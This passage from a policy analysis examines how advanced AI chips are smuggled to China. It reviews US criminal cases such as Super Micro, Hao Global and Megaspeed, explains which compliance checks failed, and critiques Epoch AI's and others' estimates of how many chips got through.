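Tracing backward is much less work than tracing forward. If investigators find one of these servers in China and can read its serial number, they have to reconstruct at most four sales. To find out where all 1,200 servers went, they have to reconstruct all 423 sales. But someone has to find a diverted server first, and BIS has no inspectors checking serial numbers in Chinese data centers.

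### Following a sample on paper

Because nobody can follow every chip, Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample through its documents. BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor would first check that the parties, quantities and destinations agree across the license papers, export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-user statement. They would then compare these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's records of what arrived. BIS already has the authority to carry out such reviews, though it is unclear how systematically it does so.

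Sampling can work well when the documents are accurate. Suppose that 24 of the 1,200 servers in the example, or 2 percent, have gone to China. A random sample of 30 would have about a 46 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 about an 88 percent chance. To follow those 100 servers to their final owners, auditors would need documents from about 160 companies. They would also have to recognize a diverted server when they reached it, and its last legal owner has a strong reason to forge a receipt.

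The method has a precedent in certification schemes for sustainable commodities, which check every company in a chain of custody. Companies join these schemes because they want to sell certified goods. A chip smuggler has no such reason to join, and buyers in China will not refuse a server because it lacks a certificate.

Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks "low" on effectiveness and would not apply them to indirect sales. They see the checks mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers. Used alone, the checks would catch only people of low to moderate sophistication, because others can forge papers or hide behind complicated corporate structures. They suggest that language models could automate much of the reading. That would help with 1,692 documents, but someone would first have to persuade companies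 in 12 countries to hand them over.

Even genuine documents show only where a chip went, which may not be where it is now. License applications and export filings show what a customer has received over time, but BIS's general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centers that BIS has approved in advance under its Validated End User program must keep such logs and report twice a year. At most other sites, an inspector may know what the owner bought but have no record of what should still be there.

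### Why small foreign resellers have less to lose

BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company without going through another government, but collecting a fine is harder if the company has no American assets or bank accounts. A criminal case usually requires extradition, which takes time even when the other government is willing to help.

A large distributor has reason to be careful because a denial order could ruin it, and an established reseller in Singapore that depends on selling Dell and Nvidia products may be nearly as careful. But a trader with a rented office and two or three buyers can earn a large profit on a single shipment, then close the company and open another under a different name. In a long chain, the sellers with the least to lose are often closest to the illegal sale.

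Resellers inside China are even harder for American courts to reach. C4ADS examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had obtained at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips, worth about $1.7 million. Many of the deals went through regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products, so they did not risk losing one. The chips were often part of large orders covering many products and suppliers, which makes them harder for US officials to spot.

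These contracts are a rare record of the last sale in the chain that outsiders can read. In one, a state-owned research institute bought four Nvidia A100 chips from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. The brief does not trace the chips back to the company that sent them to China or establish when they arrived. The A100 controls began in October 2022, so the supplier could have been selling stock that entered China legally before then.

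## What do the smuggling cases show about where detection failed?

Between November 2025 and December 2026, US prosecutors announced at least five criminal cases over advanced AI chips allegedly bound for China. According to prosecutors, someone in each case lied about the buyer, the goods or the destination, and at least some of the hardware reached China in four of the five.

Much of this is still allegation. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, have pleaded guilty, and so has Ting-Wei Sun, a broker in the Super Micro case. The table also includes Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating but have not charged.

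| Case | Goods and value | Alleged route | Dates | Latest legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro insiders | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a pass-through company, at least $510 million of them sent to China within a few weeks | United States, Taiwan, elsewhere in Southeast Asia, China | 2024–2025 | One guilty plea (October 2026), one defendant awaiting trial, two at large |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, including attempted exports | United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | October 2024–May 2025 | Owner and company pleaded guilty (October 2025); charges against two other men |
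| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips exported; 50 H200 chips and ten supercomputers stopped | United States, Malaysia and Thailand, China | September 2023–November 2025 | Charges against four people (November 2025) |
| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | United States, Malaysia, China | Arrest in October 2026 | Indictment of the owner |
| Thai front companies | 750 servers ordered for $170 million and 500 more sought; neither sale completed | United States, Thailand, China (planned) | May 2023–2024 | Charges against three people (March 2026) |
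| Megaspeed, Singapore | Nvidia chips and servers, amount in dispute | Singapore, Malaysia, China | Investigation since 2024 | No charges against the company |

The dollar figures measure different things and don't add up to a meaningful total. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) puts the total for four of the cases at roughly $974 million, but that sum combines wire payments in the Janford case with hardware values in the other three.

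### Small companies with large orders

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of the four defendants used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a real estate transaction. The first two exports, between October 2024 and January 2025, delivered 400 A100 chips. Law enforcement stopped the next two.

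FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reported that the local US attorney, Gregory Kehoe, asked why Janford, a Tampa realty company, was sending processors to Southeast Asia, and called it "a round peg in a square hole". A know-your-customer check should have raised the same question. But prosecutors allege that Janford's supplier, the owner of an Alabama electronics company, was part of the conspiracy. If so, the seller best placed to notice the mismatch did not want to question it, and someone further up the chain would have had to ask the Alabama company who its customers were.

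Hao Global was an equally unlikely buyer. The US attorney in Houston called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to Dennis. Yet it ordered 300 circuit boards, carrying 2,400 H100 and H200 chips, from the computer maker Lenovo for $55.6 million. The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that Hsu paid a $1.5 million deposit two days after another company wired Hao Global the same amount. The deposit was less than 3 percent of the price, and the two sides agreed to split the order into three transactions.

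Lenovo is not among the defendants in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. It could see that a little-known company wanted a large number of chips, which is one of BIS's red flags, but it had no access to Hao Global's bank account. According to the charges, Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Their bank was much better placed than any supplier to notice those transfers.

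The shipping papers did not help either, because Hsu and others misdescribed the goods and their recipients.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan in the same investigation. Gong's alleged partners obtained chips through buyers who said the final customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license. Workers at American warehouses then relabeled the chips with an invented brand name, and the export paperwork described them as generic computer parts. A sale inside the United States ordinarily needs no export license, so a supplier who believed the buyers would have had little reason to ask for more documents.

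The newest case follows a similar pattern on a larger scale. In October 2026 the FBI's counterintelligence chief alleged that Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, had sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI hardware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses Lui of using false paperwork and shipping through third countries. Dennis identifies the company as Earthmade Computer and the route as Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur to China, and reports $176 million in wire payments.

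On paper, each shipment would have looked like a sale to Malaysia, which ordinarily needed no license at the time. An officer at the American port would have needed a reason beyond the paperwork to doubt it.

### False answers from inside Super Micro

Prosecutors allege that two senior people at Super Micro helped to get around the company's compliance team, internal approvals and audit program.

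Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which announced the first indictment in March 2026, alleges that they told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for that company's own use, and that the company then had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

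Super Micro's compliance staff rightly asked who would use the servers. According to prosecutors, the defendants and the customer's executives answered with false documents and messages, so the staff heard the same story from the customer and two senior colleagues.

The route also looked ordinary. Workers in the United States assembled many of the servers, which then went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and on to the customer. The shipment from the United States was a transfer between two sites of the same company. Later shipments went between foreign countries, so they produced no US export filing.

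Between 2024 and 2025, the pass-through company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors quantified the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. The indictment describes a scheme that ran much longer, so the $510 million is better read as a minimum for those few weeks than as the total, which is how some accounts treat it. But prosecutors have not shown publicly that all $2.5 billion worth reached China.

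Super Micro audited the customer's purchases in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were gone and the customer's warehouse held thousands of non-working replicas. An auditor who counted boxes and compared labels with a list would have found roughly what the records listed. Spotting the replicas would also have come too late to stop the shipments, because the $510 million worth of servers had left about three months earlier.

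Some of the replicas appeared again for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them. The department's announcement describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the inspectors were fooled, so the episode is not clear evidence that a government check failed. It does show that the people running the scheme knew about the visit early enough to prepare.

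### A blocked customer with another name

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant and brought Megaspeed into the Super Micro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman who allegedly conspired with Liaw and Chang to divert servers, some of them for Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly financed the purchases and used companies he owned to hide the real buyers. One of those companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

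Super Micro was already wary of Megaspeed and had put a compliance hold on the company in late February 2025. According to the indictment, as summarized in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Sun then told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance process. Liaw allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and said in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

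A hold on one company offers little protection if an insider knows about it and can arrange for another company to place the order. The new buyer was also in Japan, a close US ally, so a sale to it would probably attract less suspicion than a sale to the company on hold.

The March announcement identifies the pass-through company only as "Company-1." It is probably not Megaspeed, because Super Micro was still auditing Company-1's purchases about six months after putting Megaspeed on hold. If they are separate companies, prosecutors are describing at least two channels out of the same manufacturer.

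Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His plea does not establish Liaw's guilt.

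Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang and Shao are fugitives.

### The $170 million order that fell through

In one case, checks by the seller and the chipmaker appear to have worked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle artificial* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a license for export to China. Tommy Shad English, an Atlanta man who claimed to represent a Thai company, signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China.

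The certificate did not stop the server company from accepting the order and, in January 2024, a payment of more than $20 million. During a compliance review that month, English asked the company to add his two partners to the email thread. The company replied that one partner's business was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai customer was among the recipients.

In February the chips' California manufacturer did its own review and could not verify the end user in Thailand. The sale did not go through.

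In this case, unlike the others, a company looked beyond the paperwork before shipment. The chipmaker checked whether a plausible user existed, even though it was not selling to the Thai company directly. If it had made the same check after the servers left, it would have learned only that they were missing.

In April 2024, after the refusal, English allegedly returned to the same server company on behalf of a second Thai company and asked for another 500 servers. He signed another certificate, and that deal failed as well. Prosecutors did not file charges until March 2026. Because a seller can drop a suspicious sale without reporting it, a refusal does not automatically give investigators a lead or warn the next seller.

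### Megaspeed: several warnings before the charges

Unlike a Florida realty company, Megaspeed was a large cloud business that bought openly. According to a 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office, it accounted for nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-center sales in one year.

The letter, which draws on a press report, describes near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia, executives based mostly in China, and chips that passed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a data center in Malaysia.

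Finding chips still in their boxes is ambiguous evidence. The data center may have been waiting for power or cooling equipment, or someone may have been storing the chips before sending them to China. Checking the same serial numbers on a later visit would help show whether the chips stayed.

The sequence of events also shows how slowly separate warnings came together:

- US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).
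- Super Micro put Megaspeed on hold in late February 2025.
- US officials and Singapore police checked the company in person in June 2025.
- Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).
- In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments publicly confirmed the investigation.
- In December 2026 prosecutors charged Shao but not Megaspeed.

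Nvidia therefore kept selling to Megaspeed for at least five months after the investigation began, and for three or four months after another supplier had stopped. Nvidia may not have known about either event, because investigators often keep a case secret from the suspect's suppliers, and one company may not tell another whom it has put on hold. Either way, a customer that one supplier distrusted could still buy from another.

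The central factual dispute is whether the chips that Megaspeed imported are all still at its sites. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company has announced an audit of its restricted chips. Megaspeed maintains that its business is "legitimate and lawful". An honest count could settle much of the dispute, but the Super Micro case shows why someone would also have to check that the machines work and are not just boxes with the right labels.

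### How the schemes came to light

| Case | Check that failed | What is public about its discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro insiders | Internal approvals, the hold on Megaspeed and the August 2025 audit | Investigators obtained messages and warehouse footage; the first lead is not public |
| Hao Global network | Suppliers' customer checks and export declarations | Federal authorities detained a shipment linked to the network |
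| Janford Realtor | Customer check by a supplier allegedly in the conspiracy | Law enforcement stopped the third and fourth exports |
| Earthmade Computer | Export paperwork and control of re-exports from Malaysia | The FBI thanked partners in government and the private sector |
| Thai front companies | The buyer's signed certificate | The seller noticed discrepancies, and the chipmaker could not verify the user |
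| Megaspeed | Suppliers' vetting, if prosecutors are right | The investigation began in 2024, before the in-person check |

Only the Thai case gives a clear account of a check exposing a problem before the goods left. In the others, prosecutors describe the evidence they eventually gathered but not what first made them suspicious, perhaps to protect an informant or an intelligence source. The cases are therefore much better evidence of which checks failed than of which ones BIS should expand.

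The June 2025 visit to Megaspeed, for example, was a post-shipment check of the kind BIS relies on. But investigators were already looking at the company, so the visit may have produced useful evidence without leading to any discovery on its own.

The cases show that once investigators have a suspect, messages between the defendants are the most useful records for proving what they knew. In the Thai case, one defendant told another to remove every mention of China from a message to possible partners. Prosecutors quote a chat in which he also assured the other defendant that "no one can hold it as evidence".

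Bank records are the other recurring source of evidence. Prosecutors cite more than $50 million in wires from China in the Hao Global case and $3.89 million in the Janford case. Export filings do not show where the buyer's money came from, so an analyst who had only the filings would miss a strong clue that a Texas company with few assets was buying for someone else.

Law enforcement also intervened late. It stopped Janford's last two exports, but only after Janford had completed the first two. In the Hao Global investigation, the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and other equipment, while the completed and attempted exports were worth at least $160 million. These interventions kept hardware out of China, but they came after the networks had found suppliers and moved money.

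### Why nearly every case has an American in it

The five criminal cases name 15 people. Ten lived in the United States when prosecutors charged them. American authorities also arrested three who lived abroad: Sun, Yuan and Stanley Yi Zheng, a defendant in the Thai case. The other two, Chang and Shao, are at large.

This pattern partly reflects where US investigators can work. They can subpoena an American company's bank records, search its warehouse and arrest its owner. A Singapore reseller that buys a server shipped directly from Taiwan and sends it to China may break the same US law without using an American bank, warehouse or port. Prosecutors could spend years on such a case and end up indicting someone in Shenzhen whom they probably can't arrest.

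The sample is therefore biased toward schemes with an American seller, broker or point of departure, so it does not show that most smuggled chips start in the United States or that small American shell companies are the main route. The cases also overrepresent people who left written evidence, because more careful smugglers are less likely to appear in a Justice Department announcement.

Cases in Singapore show some of what the American ones leave out. In July 2026 prosecutors there charged four companies and several people with fraud-related offenses. Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia, and that authorities seized 56 million Singapore dollars in assets. In November prosecutors charged a fifth person, company director Shi Bingzhe, with 41 offenses involving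 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

The charges against Shi concern false representations to the supplier in the purchase of the servers. Prosecutors may not need to prove where every server ended up, which could make the case easier to prove but also limits its use for tracing, because Singapore could win convictions without anyone learning who has the 917 servers now.

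On the other hand, the public cases probably understate how often customer checks work, because prosecutors rarely announce orders that a supplier quietly turned down. The Thai case is unusual because prosecutors brought charges even though nothing shipped.

### What Super Micro and Nvidia say

Super Micro is not a defendant. When the charges became public in March, it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, according to Converge Digest. Liaw has since left the board. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, Constantin reports. In December it blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process and said it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025, according to the Reuters story *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) in The Straits Times.

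The indictment supports part of that defense, since it describes Super Micro's compliance team as a target of the deception. But one of the three was a co-founder who sat on the board, and the orders he allegedly arranged came to $2.5 billion. Super Micro needed an independent check of such a large customer's data centers before the servers shipped, not just assurances from the executives who had brought in the business. The company had also violated export controls before (Gerut, 2026).

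According to Patel, Nvidia says it complies with the rules and cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorized channels. But *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), published in October 2026, the day after Lui's arrest, reported that US officials had highlighted gaps in the company's due diligence on smuggling.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia's technology. About a week later, the new indictment alleged that it had. Both could be true, because prosecutors can obtain private messages that Nvidia cannot. But a supplier's lack of evidence means little unless it has looked hard, and Huang had a personal reason to be careful. Inquisitr reports that he has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and The Straits Times reports that Congress is scrutinizing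 the relationship between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

Nvidia is cooperating with the government. It has also delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export violations and reviews its disclosures.

Its argument about visibility is partly right, because a chipmaker cannot follow every processor through resellers it has never dealt with. But in the Thai case, a chipmaker checked beyond its immediate customer before delivery and could not find a real user behind a $170 million order. Nvidia could reasonably do the same check for any customer that buys as much as Megaspeed did.

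## How many chips get through, and how well is that known?

The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and AI progress. The group estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling has been discovered.

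An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured in peak operations per second. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a newer B200 as about two and a half. Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 H100-equivalents came from about 466,000 actual chips.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. The first starts with chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains, then adds an allowance for undetected schemes. The second multiplies the number of vendors inside China by how much they sell. Both methods measure the same flow, so they should produce similar estimates.

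### The list of alleged diversions

For the first route, Epoch AI compiled 12 sets of allegations from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The list excludes attempts known to have failed.

Super Micro, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000, make up 89 percent of the total. Both figures are uncertain. The Super Micro figure counts all $2.5 billion of the pass-through company's purchases. Prosecutors have tied only $510 million worth to China, though they allege that most of the servers went there. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) offers some support for that allegation. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok company, and its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity in a country with only a few hundred.

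The Megaspeed entry is weaker. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in a 2025 audit. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, but they may be in warehouses Nvidia did not visit rather than in China.

### Working the first route by hand

The detection rate is the share of smuggled computing power that investigators and journalists have found. Dividing the amount found by this rate gives an estimate of the total. If the rate is a quarter, for example, the total is four times the amount found.

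| Detection rate | 282,000 divided by the rate | The same calculation after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 352,500 | 191,000 |

Dividing 282,000 by 25 percent, Epoch AI's central assumption, gives 1.13 million. The published median for this route is only about 530,000 because Epoch AI applies two kinds of discount to the 282,000 before dividing.

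Epoch AI makes one adjustment case by case. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. The midpoints give about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro and 55,500 for Megaspeed. With about 30,000 from the other ten cases, the total is about 191,000, down from 282,000 before the adjustment.

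The other discount covers false or exaggerated reports in general. Epoch AI assumes that the reporting is about 80 percent accurate, which lowers the total to about 153,000. Dividing that by 25 percent gives 612,000, which is still above 530,000, probably because midpoints only roughly approximate the distributions in Epoch AI's model.

The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. The spread of the results gives an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million for this route. Changing only the detection rate in the hand calculation gives almost the same range, from 191,000 to 1.53 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from that one input.

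Epoch AI gives two ranges for the rate. The main text has 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, while a footnote has 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5 percent. The footnote may be closer to what the model used. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, as the number of vendors does, its median is the square root of the product of the two ends, which is 24.5 percent for 10 and 60 and about 28 percent for 10 and 80. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate, which is 255,000 after discounts with a maximum of 60 percent and 191,000 with a maximum of 80 percent.

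Neither range comes from data on chips. Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier transactions. That is reasonable, but the model's detection rate has to be a share of smuggled computing power, not of schemes. If large schemes are easier to find than small ones, investigators could miss most schemes and still know about most of the smuggled chips.

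### Counting vendors in China

The second route uses a method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 Chinese distributors advertising banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so vendors can advertise openly.

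Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 vendors each sold between 204 and 12,000 smuggled chips in 2024. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips each, or roughly 117,000 chips in total. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through vendors, which raises the total to about 143,000. Its full model gives a median of 169,000.

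At the extremes, 38 vendors selling 204 chips each would total under 8,000 chips, while 150 vendors selling 12,000 each would total 1.8 million. Epoch AI's model rarely produces totals this extreme because it lets vendors differ from one another. Its interval for this route through 2025 is still wide, from 230,000 to 2.3 million, with a median of about 700,000.

The number of vendors is uncertain because one seller can run several storefronts and some sellers have no chips at all. There is even less evidence on how many chips each vendor sells. Press reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, but they also described single orders of 2,000 to 4,800. A chip that one vendor sells to another could also be counted twice.

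Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual cards. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every listing matched those averages, the total would be about 98,000 chips. They warn that some listings are probably fake, and treat the search mainly as evidence that a market exists.

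### Why the combined median is 660,000

Epoch AI gives more weight to the first route because some of its cases have specific quantities from indictments. A weighted average of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, would therefore be below their midpoint of 615,000. The published median is higher because Epoch AI averages the random draws from the two routes and then takes the median of the results.

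Suppose, for example, that two routes each have three equally likely answers: 200, 500 and 2,000. The median for each route is 500. Averaging each answer from one route with each answer from the other gives nine results, and their median is 1,100. The median rises because an answer of 2,000 pulls an average up further than an answer of 200 pulls it down.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one route is often averaged with a lower draw from the other. The two routes share some of the same cases, and each could be wrong in ways that the other does not correct, so their errors may not cancel as those of independent measurements would. If Epoch AI had picked one route at random for each draw, the lower bound would be between 180,000 and 230,000 and the upper bound between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. That wider interval better reflects what is known.

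### Earlier estimates

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 140,000 (from Grunewald and Fist) | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents through 2025 | – | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| 90% interval for that total | – | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Grunewald and Fist considered two smuggling methods. In one, shell companies buy small lots for resale by the vendors described above. In the other, a cloud company buys 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverts 40 to 99 percent of them. They saw only a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using this second method on a large scale in 2024. The two largest entries on Epoch AI's list look much more like the second method than the first, so Grunewald and Fist may have put too little weight on large buyers.

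*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and a new simulation for 2025. The simulation first gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents. After the Super Micro indictment became public, the analyst raised the lower bound, which increased the median by 30 percent to 312,000.

ChinaTalk appears to have calculated its interval through 2025 by adding the low ends for the two years, and then the high ends. That makes it wider than a proper 90 percent interval for the sum, unless the errors in the two years move together.

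Epoch AI's estimate is higher partly because it assumes newer chips. It counts about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 as H100s or H200s, versus about 67 percent in the CNAS model, and assumes more of the powerful B200s and B300s in 2025 than ChinaTalk does. The gap in the number of chips is smaller. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 through 2025, compared with 378,000 when it adds up the earlier estimates.

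The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence that any of them is right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI reused the CNAS vendor method, and all three relied on many of the same news reports.

Tallies based only on documents are far smaller. C4ADS (2026) used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1 percent of the value of the Super Micro servers. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

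### New evidence since April 2026

Epoch AI's estimate is now seven months old, and three later developments bear on it.

Nvidia has since visited more Megaspeed warehouses and says it has identified "substantially" all of the company's chips, according to Grunewald. If that is true, the second-largest entry on Epoch AI's list should fall to nearly zero. Removing Megaspeed from the hand calculation lowers the estimate at a 25 percent detection rate from 612,000 to about 434,000. But Nvidia has not published how many chips it found in the additional warehouses. It also told US officials that it had visited eight data-center operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

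However, a press investigation found that a former Megaspeed executive had helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*. Grunewald reports that the figure comes from two people who know the executive, and it is unclear how many of the chips Megaspeed bought. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) adds that the network supplied either chips or access to their computing power, and that the account did not establish how much hardware physically reached China.

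Taken at face value, the report would raise the known total from 282,000 H100-equivalents to between 411,000 and 522,000, depending on how much it overlaps with chips already counted. That would be 62 to 79 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000. If so, either much more of the smuggling has been detected than Epoch AI assumed, or the true total is well above 660,000. Dividing the new known total by the old detection rate of 25 percent would be a mistake, because each discovery raises the detection rate as well as the known amount.

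The third development is a check that relies on customs records instead of vendors or indictments. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has much more reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs than to hide the goods from Chinese customs.

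The $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the value per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI uses for Super Micro's servers. The number could be half that if Chinese importers declared black-market prices. The two countries' records can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, a gap this large on one route makes it hard to believe that only a few tens of thousands of chips get through in total.

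### A small share of the world, a large share of China

Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, roughly what the American AI company xAI had then. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) similarly equates an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two leading AI supercomputers. Epoch AI finds that new global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so the smuggled share will shrink unless smuggling keeps growing.

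For China the same chips matter much more. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally, through imports and its own production. Adding the smuggled chips gives these shares:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of the computing power in China |
|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% |
| 660,000 | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 57% |

The smuggled share also depends on whether China's computing power includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which they can generally do legally. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 25 percent of the computing power inside the country, or 16 percent of the total when rented chips are included.

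H100-equivalents may understate the value of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. That comparison uses rated performance, which may differ from performance in practice, and Nvidia's chips have more mature software than Huawei's. But Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

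### Does smuggling defeat the controls?

Grunewald and Fist argue that smuggling "significantly undermines" the controls. *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis from the British think tank BISI, goes further and describes the controls as systematically circumvented. Chinese developers have a strong reason to want American chips. In mid-2025, the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training as the best one China could legally import. Of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two used Chinese chips for training.

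Yet Grunewald and Fist also conclude that the controls "still significantly constrain Chinese companies". They quote the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* supports their conclusion with aggregate figures: 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

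Legal sales give some idea of how much China would buy without export controls. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. That is about three times Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips smuggled through 2025. Smugglers have supplied a lot of computing power, but probably much less than an open market would have.

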